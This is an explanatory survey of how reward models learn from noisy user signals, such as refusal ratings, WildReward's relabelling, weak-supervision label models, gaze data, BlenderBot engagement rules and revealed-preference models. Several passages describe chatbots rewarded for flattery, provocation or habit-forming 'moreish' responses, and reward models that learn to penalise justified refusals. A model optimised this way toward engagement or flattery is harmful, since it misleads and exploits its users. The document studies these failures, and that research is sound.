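Comparisons and ratings show that people strongly dislike refusals. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, cites an analysis by Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, in which refusing on ethical grounds cut a response's win rate from 36% to 8%. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people evaluate correct answers, false answers and, in most conditions, refusals in which the system said it was unable to answer. Participants recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones, but were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. Explaining a refusal helped only when refusals were infrequent.

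Those refusals were for lack of knowledge, whereas *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) studied refusals of risky requests. Participants rated how ethically appropriate each response was. The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in their ratings, and the user's intent only 0.04%. People apparently disliked refusals of malicious requests about as much as refusals of innocent ones, which would lead to a high error rate on justified refusals. Han and colleagues at Meta found that their model of heart reactions penalised valid refusals.

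Whether users keep chatting is a weaker signal. Kireyev searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for nearly identical risky prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Since chance partly determines which prompts are refused, comparing what users did next gives an estimate of the effect of a refusal. Of the 13 combinations of model and collection with enough data, seven showed a clear drop of 3 to 17 percentage points in the share of users who sent another message after a refusal. The other six showed no clear effect.

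If users rejected 27% of the good refusals in the example, 17 points above the rate for compliant answers, the refusals would still lead by 67% to 34%. An effect this large could reverse the order of two responses of similar quality, but not of these two. In one of the six unclear cases, the estimated effect was a rise of 8 points, with a wide margin of error. Kireyev attributes the rise to users who repeated the refused request. A labelling rule based on conversation length would count these repeated requests in the refusal's favour.

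*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that when the same circumstances bias many paid annotators' labels in the same direction on the same kind of prompt, a reward model will probably learn that bias.

### Limits on learning from noisy labels alone

Zhu and colleagues express the problem as a ratio that they call relative signal strength. For two classes, it is

(P(Y = 1 | x) − 1/2) / (P(Y* = 1 | x) − 1/2),

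or zero if this is negative. In the example, compliant answers have a signal strength of 0.8, because both probabilities are below one half. Refusals have a signal strength of zero, because most are good but most of their labels are negative.

In some datasets, up to a share ε of the items may have a signal too weak to rely on. With two classes, no method can then guarantee an error rate less than ε/2 above the best possible without information beyond the noisy labels, however many labels it has. With enough data, ordinary training that ignores the noise guarantees an error rate within about ε of the best possible, so more elaborate methods that use only the noisy labels can improve the worst-case guarantee by at most about ε/2.

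Error rates that vary do not always upset a ranking. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that the order survives if three conditions hold:

- The error rates depend only on a score that ranks items in their true order.
- Errors are most common for items that are about equally likely to be good or bad, and become rarer towards either extreme.
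- The difference a − b does not increase as items get better.

The refusal example breaks the last condition, since a − b is 0.7 for the better kind of response and 0 for the worse.

Menon and colleagues show that label errors don't change the best classifier if good and bad responses of each kind have equal error rates, always below one half. The ranking can still change. Suppose one response has a 0.9 probability of being good and an error rate of 40%, while another has a 0.7 probability and an error rate of 10%. Their chances of a positive label are 0.58 and 0.66. Both are still above one half, so their classification is unchanged, but the worse response now scores higher. This matters for reward models because developers use them mainly to rank responses.

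Menon and colleagues also tested the harmless kind of noise by training a simple linear model to tell handwritten sixes from sevens, with most of the label errors on the digits that were hardest to tell apart. With 30% of the training labels wrong, the model still classified about 94% of the test digits correctly. In contrast, when Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of comparisons with the closest scores, he nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned. Reversing the same number of clear-cut comparisons left it largely intact. Wu made every label on the targeted pairs wrong, whereas no label in the digit experiment was more likely to be wrong than right.

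### Error rates that vary by relation

In relation extraction, error rates vary between relations. Riedel and colleagues found more false positives for nationality than for one place containing another. Dumitrache and colleagues later looked at 16 relations in 2,500 sentences with distantly supervised labels. They paid 15 people to read each sentence and mark every relation it expressed, and used majority votes on half of the sentences to check the labels.

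The share of false positives varied widely and was over 90% for a person's origin and place of death. Freebase often lists the same city as the place where someone lived and died, so sentences about living there get both labels. For example, one sentence said that Tony McKay moved to New York City at 17 to study architecture, and its labels included *place of death*. Dumitrache and colleagues doubted that any classifier could learn much from such labels, whatever the algorithm or amount of data.

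Sentences about moving to a city consistently get a wrong positive label, and good refusals often get a wrong negative one. Both kinds of error fall on a recognisable kind of text, so a classifier can learn to predict them.

Dumitrache and colleagues then used the annotators' answers to change the labels of 235,000 training sentences. The annotators had often marked birthplace and origin together, and had treated an organisation's leaders as its members. Adding the missing labels in these cases raised the F1 score from 0.20 to 0.37. Correcting directly for false positives, by lowering every *place of death* label by the measured error rate, left the score almost unchanged at 0.21. They attribute this to how few such labels there were in the training and test data. The experiment therefore supports adding missing labels, but provides little evidence about correcting false positives.

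### WildReward

The reward model WildReward is a clearer test of a targeted repair. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to sort the follow-up messages in WildChat into five levels of satisfaction: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. Most of the messages were neutral.

Two further steps changed some of these labels. In the first, Peng and colleagues looked for hidden approval among the neutral messages, relabelling a message as positive if it closely resembled an approving message within two turns. This added about 12,310 positive labels, an increase of 29%. They had checked 20 such cases and found that 90% supported the relabelling.

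The second step dealt with refusals. While reading 200 classified messages, the researchers had noticed users complaining when the chatbot correctly refused a sensitive request. They used gpt-oss-120b to check, for each negative label, whether the chatbot had refused and whether the request was harmful. This corrected about 572 of the 186,000 labels in the final set, which excluded the remaining neutral messages.

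The four remaining levels have an order but no fixed distance between them, so Peng and colleagues used an ordinal model. For a response x with level y from 1 to 4, it estimates the probabilities that y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Training applies binary cross-entropy to each of these three questions and adds up the losses. The score is

R(x) = 1 + P(y > 1 | x) + P(y > 2 | x) + P(y > 3 | x).

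If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6, which is the expected level.

They compared an eight-billion-parameter version with eight conventional reward models from 2024, some of them much larger. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | WildReward | Conventional models |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 84.8–95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 70.5–92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 71.5–80.0 |
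| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 42.1–62.8 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 59.2–64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 60.6–64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 59.7–70.2 |

WildReward had the highest score on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style and length are misleading, and on the PPE test of factual correctness. It was near the bottom on RewardBench and within the range of conventional reward models on the other benchmarks. Peng and colleagues used it to train Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, whose average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6.

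The instructions allowed the labelling model to judge the response itself if a user's message was unclear, and to label the message as positive engagement or rejection accordingly. Some of the labels behind these results may therefore reflect a capable language model's opinion as well as users' reactions, and the paper does not report how many.

For a given number of examples, reward models trained on messages from ten times as many users performed better. This would be expected if many label errors are peculiar to individual users, because such errors average out across users. Errors caused by a bias that most users share, such as a dislike of refusals, would not.

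### The effect of 572 labels

Peng and colleagues retrained the four-billion-parameter version, leaving out each of the two steps in turn. They tested the results on RM-Bench's safety questions, which include one set where the better response is a refusal and another where it is a helpful answer.

| Training data | Refusing is right | Answering is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps | 90.4% | 72.0% |
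| Without the search for hidden approval | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without the correction for refusals | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without either step | 39.7% | 95.5% |

The 572 labels make up 0.3% of the data. Random errors at that rate would have had no noticeable effect, and even a model trained on purely random labels would score about 50% when choosing between two responses. The model scored 28.5%, so it had learned to prefer the wrong response. It nearly always preferred an answer to a refusal, which also explains its 97.0% on the other set, where answering was correct.

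The damage from label errors depends on the error rate within each kind of response, so the overall error rate is a poor guide to it. Chatbots also tend to word their refusals alike, which makes a systematic error in the labels of refusals easy for a reward model to learn from a few hundred examples.

Peng and colleagues describe the retraining in two ways. They say in one place that they excluded the corrected data, and in another that leaving out the correction gave justified refusals negative labels. The model would have lacked examples of good refusals in the first case and had them with the wrong labels in the second. Either could explain the result, but only the second directly tests label noise.

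The correction also lowered accuracy where answering is right by 25 points. Making the model favour refusals more was only part of its effect. The model's accuracy where refusing is right and its accuracy where answering is right would add up to 100 if it always refused or always answered, and the correction raised their sum from 125.5 to 162.4. If every mistake counts equally, the corrected model makes fewer mistakes when refusing is right in more than about 29% of cases. Where most requests that look risky are harmless, a developer would prefer the corrected model only if they considered helping with a dangerous request much worse than refusing a harmless one.

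### Finding the errors

Peng and colleagues could make this repair because they knew what to look for. They also had a rule that a complaint was unjustified if the request was harmful and the chatbot had refused it. This rule replaces the user's judgment with the developer's. It could be wrong when someone mentions self-harm, gets a curt refusal and complains, because the instructions list self-harm as a harmful topic and treat refusing as correct.

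Other label errors cannot be fixed by a simple rule. For example, if a user insists that a correct answer is wrong, fixing the label requires knowing the answer.

An automatic method would not require knowing where the errors are. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that compares each label with the model's predictions for responses of similar meaning. It matches a chosen share of the labels to predictions and leaves out those that fit worst. This can remove an isolated mistake among many correct labels, and the method outperformed earlier ones in the paper's experiments.

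However, when most labels of a certain kind are wrong, the correct ones are the exceptions. Of 100 refusals in the invented example, 19 have positive labels, and 18 of those are correct. The other 81 have negative labels, and 72 of those are wrong. A filter that removed the 19 positive labels because they are the minority would raise the error rate among the refusals from 73% to 89%. Pan and colleagues argue that the labels their method keeps contain much less noise than the full set, but that claim would be false here.

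Knowing that the errors concern refusals is not always enough either. With the right error rates for each kind of response, a developer can reverse the formula, as Menon and colleagues do:

p(x) = (P(Y = 1 | x) − b(x)) / (1 − a(x) − b(x)).

For the refusals, this gives 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.9, the correct value. But if the developer believes that users reject 70% of good refusals, when they actually reject 80%, the result is 0.45. If the developer believes the rate is 85%, the result is 1.8, which is impossible. Relabelling individual responses, as Peng and colleagues did, avoids the need to estimate a rate this precisely.

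Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, conclude that learning from noisy labels is impossible in general without some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. Their lower bound on the error holds even if some items are certain to be positive. Such items were enough to estimate the action propensity when it was constant within a known group, but they do not help if the error rate can vary from item to item.

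As with uncopied responses, a developer can get clean labels by having people judge a sample. In the example, 100 refusals and 100 compliant answers would easily be enough to show that the log ranks them in the wrong order. But the developer would have to sample refusals separately. An error that affects 0.3% of the labels in WildReward's training data would be absent from more than half of random samples of 200 labels. A sample would need about 1,000 labels to have a 95% chance of including the error even once.

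Dumitrache and colleagues' task came with a list of relations, so they did not have to decide which groups to check. A log has no comparable list of the kinds of response that users misjudge. Kireyev's method could help to draw one up by showing which features change what users do. It applies to any feature that varies between responses to nearly the same prompt, such as length, hedging or formatting. People would still have to read some of the responses to decide whether the users were right.

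## Combining several signals

Comparing several signals may expose errors that a developer cannot find by inspecting one. If a user copies a response and then asks for a correction, the two actions conflict, and over many responses such conflicts help show which signals are less reliable. Weak supervision made this idea a general method, with distant supervision as one of several sources of labels. The method relies on the fifth assumption, that the signals' errors are independent given the judgement.

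### From one rule to many

Statistical methods for combining unreliable signals are older than distant supervision. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) studied patient records, where observers can make mistakes and nobody knows the true answer. They estimated each observer's error rates with the EM algorithm, which alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating the error rates.

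1. Start with a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority's.
2. Treating those answers as correct, estimate how often each observer gives each kind of wrong answer.
3. Recalculate the probability of every possible answer, with more weight on reliable observers, and return to step 2.

Each round fits the records at least as well as the one before, although the process can stop at a solution that is not the best.

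Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, replaced the observers with labelling rules. Each rule is a short program that votes 1 (true), −1 (false) or 0 (no vote) on an item. For a sentence naming a gene and a disease, one rule might look the pair up in a database, which is ordinary distant supervision, and another might check the wording. A label model then estimates how often each rule votes and how often its votes are right, by finding the values that make the observed votes most probable. It turns the votes on each item into a probability p that the true label is positive, and the classifier trains on

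loss = p · loss(positive) + (1 − p) · loss(negative).

Ratner and his co-authors tried this on three relation-extraction projects whose developers had previously put the rules in a fixed order and used the first vote. F1 rose in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.9 points.

Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, built a complete system around the method and worked out that it helps little when items have few votes, because there are few conflicts to resolve, or very many, because a simple majority is then usually right. The label model beat the majority vote by 7.0 points on a radiology task with 2.3 votes per item, but by only 0.1 on a chemistry task with 1.2.

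Logs of copies and hearts are even sparser. If rules can abstain, a missing copy can count as no vote instead of a vote against the response, but copies and hearts can then only vote in favour. They would agree whenever both voted, so a method that learns from disagreement would rate them as perfect. The developer needs some signals that can count against a response, such as retries or complaints, or else has to treat a missing action as disapproval again.

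### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, showed that three independent rules are enough to calculate the accuracies directly. Write the judgement Y* and each vote v as 1 or −1, and let

aᵢ = E[vᵢY*] = 2 × (accuracy of rule i) − 1,

which is 1 for a perfect rule and 0 for a coin toss. Y* squared is always 1, so vᵢvⱼ = (vᵢY*)(vⱼY*). If the rules err independently, and each is as accurate on good responses as on bad ones, then

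E[v₁v₂] = a₁a₂, E[v₁v₃] = a₁a₃, E[v₂v₃] = a₂a₃.

The left-hand sides require no judgements. Each is the share of responses on which two rules agree, minus the share on which they disagree. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives

a₁² = E[v₁v₂] · E[v₁v₃] / E[v₂v₃].

Suppose rules 1 and 2 agree on 74% of responses, rules 1 and 3 on 66%, and rules 2 and 3 on 62%. The three left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. This gives a₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so a₁ = 0.8 and rule 1 is right 90% of the time. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives a₂ = 0.6 and a₃ = 0.4, so rules 2 and 3 are right 80% and 70% of the time.

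The label model uses these accuracies to weight each rule's vote. If rule 1 labels a response good and the other two label it bad, a majority vote labels it bad. If half of all responses are good, the label model gives this response a 49% chance of being good, because 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 for good and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 for bad.

The square root also has a negative solution. Rules with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree exactly as often as these three, so the method has to assume that most of the rules are better than chance. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) states this condition as more than half of the rules being better than chance. A signal can be better than chance over a whole log but worse than chance on one kind of response. In the invented refusal example, only 27% of the labels on refusals were correct, and other signals may also reflect users' dislike of being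 refused.

The assumption that a rule is equally accurate on good and bad responses is also unrealistic for copying, since users don't copy most good responses. Lee and colleagues describe a version of the calculation, published by Jaffe and others in 2015, that avoids this assumption by also using the votes of three rules at a time. It still requires the rules' errors to be independent.

### Signals with a shared cause

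Suppose the three rules are copying, a long reading time and a return visit the next day. A long response takes more time to read and contains more to copy, and the user may come back to finish it. Flattery could also raise all three signals if users spend longer reading praise, copy it and return for more. The kind of request may be another shared cause, since it also affects how often users copy.

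Suppose that half of all bad responses are long, and that each signal is positive for 60% of the long ones and 20% of the short ones. Each signal is then positive for 40% of bad responses. If the errors were independent, all three signals would be positive for 0.4³ = 6.4% of bad responses. The actual figure is (0.6³ + 0.2³) / 2 = 11.2%, nearly twice what the label model predicts.

Stronger dependence can reverse the ratings of the signals. Suppose we replace the return visit with whether the user's follow-up message is free of complaints, a signal that is right 90% of the time. Copying and reading time are each right 60% of the time, but they agree on 90% of responses because both depend on response length. The follow-up signal agrees with each of them on 58% of responses, since its errors are independent of theirs. The three left-hand sides are then 0.80 for copying and reading time, and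 0.16 for each of them with the follow-up signal.

| Signal | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 60% | 95% |
| Reading time | 60% | 95% |
| Follow-up without a complaint | 90% | 59% |

The label model now ignores the follow-up unless the other two signals disagree. Its labels are right 64% of the time, whereas labels from the follow-up alone would be right 90% of the time. If half of all responses are good, and a user reads one slowly, copies it and then complains about it, the model gives that response a 99.6% chance of being good, while the true chance is 15%.

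More data would not reveal the mistake, because with three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies, the wrong estimates fit the log exactly. Ratner and colleagues give a more extreme example in the Snorkel paper, with five rules that always vote together and are right half the time, and five independent rules that are each right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all the rules are independent rates the first five at 100% and the second five at 50%, because under that assumption perfect agreement implies higher accuracy than near-perfect agreement.

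### Modelling the dependencies

The usual response is to include the dependencies in the label model. In the 2016 paper, developers could specify that two rules were similar, or that one corrected or reinforced another. Doing so raised F1 by 2.3 points on a task of finding disease names. For two similar rules, the model adds a term that makes them more likely to agree whatever the true answer is, so it treats their agreement as weaker evidence for that answer.

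Users of Snorkel had trouble specifying dependencies between rules by hand. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (Bach, He and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that finds them from the rules' votes alone. It predicts each rule's votes from those of the others, allowing for the unknown true label, and keeps only the dependencies that improve the prediction enough. This raised F1 by an average of 1.5 points in existing applications. The method's guarantee holds only if there are enough better-than-chance rules to estimate the true labels and the model can represent the real dependencies. Adding every plausible dependency instead is risky, because *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* (Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski, 2021) found that unnecessary dependencies can cause substantial errors even when they look sensible.

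In the example, knowing that copying and reading time share their errors is not enough. The developer has to drop the equation that links them, which leaves

a_copy · a_follow-up = 0.16 and a_read · a_follow-up = 0.16.

The true values, 0.2 for copying and reading time and 0.8 for the follow-up, satisfy both equations, but the equations also hold if the two numbers are swapped. A fourth signal whose errors have a separate cause would show which solution is correct. If it were right 70% of the time, its products with copying and the follow-up would be 0.08 and 0.32, and the follow-up's value would come out as √(0.16 × 0.32 / 0.08) = 0.8, which is correct. The developer therefore needs at least three signals with separate causes of error. Return visits could not be the fourth signal if they also depend on length.

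### Judges, annotators and logs

Most recent applications to language models combine automated judges. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) presented Weaver, which picks one answer from many by using a label model to weight up to 33 reward models and language-model judges. They assumed independence, discarded the weakest judges and used true labels for 1% of the data, mainly to estimate how many answers were correct. Weaver picked correct answers to reasoning and maths questions more often than plain averaging did.

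The independence assumption does not fit such judges well. On data from the same project, Lee and colleagues found that Jaffe's method did worse than plain averaging in 7 of 10 settings. They improved it by converting the scores to votes at thresholds that reduce the visible signs of dependence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine carries about as much information as two or three independent judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) lists likely reasons for the dependence, including shared training data, similar designs and reused prompts.

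*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) adds hidden causes such as wordiness to the label model. By default, it treats the hidden cause that explains the most shared variation as quality, which would be length in the invented example. The alternative is to identify quality using a small set of human ratings. In the example, the follow-up is right 85% of the time when it contradicts both other signals, so if people judged ten such cases, the majority would favour the follow-up about 99% of the time.

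Two of the same researchers later proved that some such outside information is necessary. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) models scores as the sum of quality and one nuisance, such as length. In this simple model, different mixtures of the two produce the same pattern of scores, so even unlimited data cannot show which is quality. The missing information comes from experiments in which a program changes a response's length or formatting but not its substance, and the same judges score both versions. The method then gives less weight to whatever made the scores change. The method beat earlier ones on 11 of 12 datasets.

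A developer could try this with users by showing the long and short versions to different people at random, since reading one version would affect how a person responds to the other. The difference in how often they copy the answer would measure the effect of length, provided the extra words didn't change their judgement of it. The extra words probably would change it if users prefer concise answers.

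Researchers have also applied label models to human preference data. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's steps to annotators who compare two responses, then gives more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. A five-to-nothing vote counts for more than a three-to-two vote, although the formula never reduces a weight below one half.

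Little work applies label models to logged actions. Han and colleagues balance the score from their user-signal model against scores for helpfulness and safety, which combines several objectives but doesn't estimate how accurately each one reflects the judgement. Methods designed for judges would also need changes to work on logged actions. According to *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026), Weaver removes any judge that votes the same way on too many items. If silence counted as a negative vote, this filter would remove signals as rare as heart reactions.

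### Learning from mouse and eye movements

In their webcam study, Chang and colleagues asked users for their judgements and learned which behaviour predicted them. The 59 paid workers completed 1,336 question-and-answer tasks, asking at least three questions about each topic they chose from Wikipedia. In 695 tasks, they saw responses from two language models side by side and stated which they preferred. The other 641 tasks showed one response at a time. The website recorded mouse position and estimated gaze position about ten times a second.

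For the side-by-side tasks, Chang and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the worker's stated preference. Its inputs included the time spent on each response, the furthest point the worker reached and the length of the text. They used the predictions to train eight small language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more probable and rejected ones less so. GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' answers to 300 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The last column of the table gives the average gain over the same models before DPO, with a standard error of about 0.05.

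| Source of the preferences | Accuracy | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reads only the text | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Random forest without mouse data | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Random forest without gaze data | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Random forest with both | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| Workers' stated preferences | – | 0.11 |

The two headline results, 64% accuracy and a gain of 0.35, come from different versions. Adding gaze data made the predictions slightly more accurate but the trained models worse, and Chang and colleagues suspect that the random forest fit noise in that data. The best version's responses were about 11% shorter than before training, so its gain did not come from encouraging long answers.

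Surprisingly, predicted preferences worked better than stated ones. Chang and colleagues point out that predictions come with a degree of confidence, which their training method used, while stated preferences do not. The two conditions therefore differ in training method as well as in the source of the labels.

The 64% may be somewhat too high because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features with a random forest trained on all the data, including the comparisons they later used for testing. With every feature included, accuracy was 60.7%. In a like-for-like comparison, adding the behavioural features to the text-reading model raised its accuracy from 55.5% to 59.0%.

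They also checked the quality scores with human raters, but only for one language model and 30 questions. The raters preferred the version trained with mouse and gaze data to the model it started from, but saw no such improvement in the text-only version. They did not test the mouse-only version that produced the 0.35.

The meaning of the mouse movements depended on the page. Workers read the left-hand response faster than the right-hand one. They looked most at the opening words of the right-hand response, but nearer the middle of the first lines in the left-hand one. They finished short responses quickly and reread them, often with the mouse elsewhere. Longer responses overflowed their boxes, so workers had to move the mouse there to scroll, and it followed their gaze much more closely. As a result, mouse data improved quality about twice as much for long responses as for short ones. The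 same movements could be much less informative on a page where text scrolls differently.

The sample of people is also narrow, with 27 workers completing 80% of the tasks. The test comparisons therefore probably came largely from people whose behaviour was also in the training data. Adding information about which of the most active workers was responding did not improve the predictions, which is mildly reassuring, but accuracy could still be lower for new users.

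Chang and colleagues found single responses much harder to assess. When they used the same kinds of behaviour to predict a worker's rating of one response, R² was only about 0.05. They did better at predicting whether a worker preferred the current response to the previous one, with 62.9% accuracy on a balanced sample of 248. An ordinary chat log is closer to these cases than to the side-by-side tasks.

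### Calibration on judged responses

This approach is calibration, because people's stated judgements determine what the behaviour means. In distant supervision, a developer decides in advance that a copy or a long reading time is a positive label. Chang and colleagues instead estimate

P(Y* = 1 | behaviour, x)

from cases where they know both the behaviour and the stated judgement. If slow reading turned out to indicate confusion, their model could count it against a response. It also has no need to assume that signals err independently or do better than chance.

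In the invented example, 200 human-judged responses would be enough to calibrate the label model. The follow-up signal would match the human judgment on about 180 of them, and the copying signal on about 120. Users would have read slowly, copied and then complained about roughly 37 of the responses. People would judge only five or six of those good, whereas the label model had given such responses a 99.6% chance of being good.

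The estimates apply to the people and the page in the sample, and to the kind of judgement the developer asked for. Chang and colleagues' model also needs the behaviour as an input, so it cannot score a response that nobody has read. To score new text, a developer would have to label logged responses with this model and then train an ordinary reward model on those labels. Any calibration errors would carry over to the reward model, and the developer would have to collect new judgements if the page were redesigned.

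## Engagement and considered judgement

Before calibrating a signal, a developer has to decide what to ask people about. Suppose a user sends a chatbot a long reply, and the log records this action. On reflection, the user might say that the chatbot response that prompted it was bad. This is the judgement (Y*). The response may also have helped or harmed them, whatever they say about it. Logged labels can work because action, judgement and benefit often agree. The sixth assumption, that the action expresses a judgement, fails when they differ.

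### Three hard cases

| User | Label from replying or returning | Judgement on reflection | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies at length because the chatbot insulted him | 1 | Bad | None |
| Leaves because the answer was complete | 0 | Good | Clear |
| Returns every night and wishes he did not | 1 | Good for each response, bad for the habit | Doubtful |

A user who has been insulted writes more than he would have after a polite response, because he wants to defend himself. A rule that favors responses with long user replies therefore gives the insulting response a better label than the polite one.

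The commuter left because a train arrived, which had nothing to do with the chatbot, but the user with the complete answer left because of the last response. A method that correctly traced this user's exit to that response would still give the response the wrong label, since the user left satisfied.

A user who visits every night may have no complaint about any single response but still regret how much he uses the system overall. A label on one response can't capture that regret.

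Users' considered judgement of a response can also differ from whether it benefits them. Someone who gets warm praise for a weak business plan may still call the response good after thinking it over, and then lose money on the plan. Asking users for their considered opinion would not reveal this error.

Relation extraction has a similar gap between what is true in the world and what a sentence expresses, but there anyone can check what the sentence expresses by reading it. Reading a chat transcript would reveal an insult, but it often would not show whether a user who left was satisfied, or that a user who visits every night regrets it. Someone has to ask the users, and their answers may depend on when they are asked.

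### Four kinds of label from BlenderBot

Most replies to a chatbot contain little information about its previous response. Peng and colleagues found that roughly 70% of the follow-up messages in WildChat were new requests unrelated to what the chatbot had just written.

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, compared labels based on whether users replied with labels based on what they wrote. They used public logs from BlenderBot, a social chatbot that Meta had put online. The logs covered August 2022 to January 2023 and held 3.1 million chatbot responses and as many user messages. Pang and colleagues tried four kinds of labelling rule, each based on the user's next message:

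- **Reply:** the response gets a 1 if the user wrote again.
- **Length:** it gets a 1 if the next message had at least k words, with k set to 5 or 20.
- **Sentiment:** it gets a 1 if the next message had at least five words and a classifier trained on tweets found it positive. A looser version also accepted neutral messages.
- **Joy:** it gets a 1 if the next message had at least five words and an emotion classifier found joy in it.

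For each rule, they trained a 355-million-parameter version of the language model RoBERTa as a reward model to predict the label from the conversation so far. A three-billion-parameter BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate responses, and they selected the one the reward model scored highest. The baseline was BlenderBot without this step. As a further control, they selected the candidate to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability.

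Five crowdworkers compared each new response with the baseline's, and the majority vote decided the result. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons that the new response won minus the percentage it lost. GPT-3.5 judged whether responses were controversial, unfriendly or seeking information, and it agreed with the researchers on such questions more than 90% of the time.

| How the response was chosen | Lead over baseline | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
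|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| Most probable candidate | +3.0 | 16.0% | 7.0% | 43.0% |
| User replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Reply of 5 words or more | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| Reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Positive or neutral, and 5 words | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| Positive, and 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
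| Joy, and 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

The "user replied" rule did not improve the chatbot and made it more controversial. Pang and colleagues suggest that provoking a user may draw one more message, as with the insult. The rule also had little room to help, because the reward model's average score for the baseline's responses was already 0.957. Picking the best of 20 responses raised it to 0.999.

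The 20-word rule had the largest lead with raters, although its responses were unfriendly slightly more often. The joy rule had almost as large a lead and halved the share of controversial responses. When Pang and colleagues excluded responses that were off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere, the joy rule had the larger lead, at about 17 points compared with about 16 for the 20-word rule.

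Some of these differences are uncertain. The "user replied" rule had only 100 human comparisons, so its lead of −1 point has a standard error of about 8 points. With 200 responses per model, the fall in controversial responses under the joy rule is clearly larger than chance would explain, but the rise from 17% to 24.5% is borderline. Reranking accounts for part of the gains. In a direct comparison with the most probable candidate, the 20-word rule led by 7.5 points and the joy rule by 4.

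The raters also took no part in the conversations. Their instructions defined a good response as "sensible, engaging, and friendly", which favours a rule that selects for cheerful replies. Their votes are evidence about quality, but they do not record the users' own judgements or measure benefit.

A joy label can also give a good response a low score. A user who writes about a death in the family is unlikely to answer even a kind response with joy, so the response would probably get a 0. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that steering away from controversy could discourage serious conversations, for example about injustice. They also tried labelling replies by anger or disgust, which might have identified the insulted user directly. They dropped this label because the reward model predicted it correctly only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

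### Inconsistent preferences

Inferring people's wishes from their behaviour relies on revealed preference, the economists' principle that people's choices show what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a formal model in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to show how this principle can mislead even a company that only wants to make its users happy. They had social media in mind, but an "item" in their model could equally be a chatbot's response. Their argument has five premises.

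1. A user has an impulsive side, system 1, and a forward-looking side, system 2. What the user really wants is what system 2 wants.
2. An item is worth v to system 2 on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, system 2 is still interested with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
3. With probability p, an item appeals to system 1, and the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", as with potato chips.
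4. System 2 decides whether to visit at all. It knows that system 1 may prolong the visit, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative.
5. The company observes how long users stay, but not how much they benefit.

A visit then has two phases. While system 2 is interested, the user gains v − W per item, for an average of 1 / (1 − q) items. After that, system 1 keeps the user there for an average of p / (1 − p) more items, each of which wastes time worth W. Adding the phases gives

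expected length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p).

Both q and p make visits longer, but q raises the benefit and p lowers it. Here is an invented example with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Version of the chatbot | q | p | Expected length | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds users' interest for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
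| Harder to put down | 4/5 | 4/5 | 9 | 1 |

Visits to the two new versions have the same average length, so a company that looked only at that number would consider them equally good. If it kept raising p, the average visit would lengthen to ten responses, where the benefit would be zero, and any further increase would make the user stop coming. The company would see engagement rise steadily and then drop to zero, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to quitting "cold turkey".

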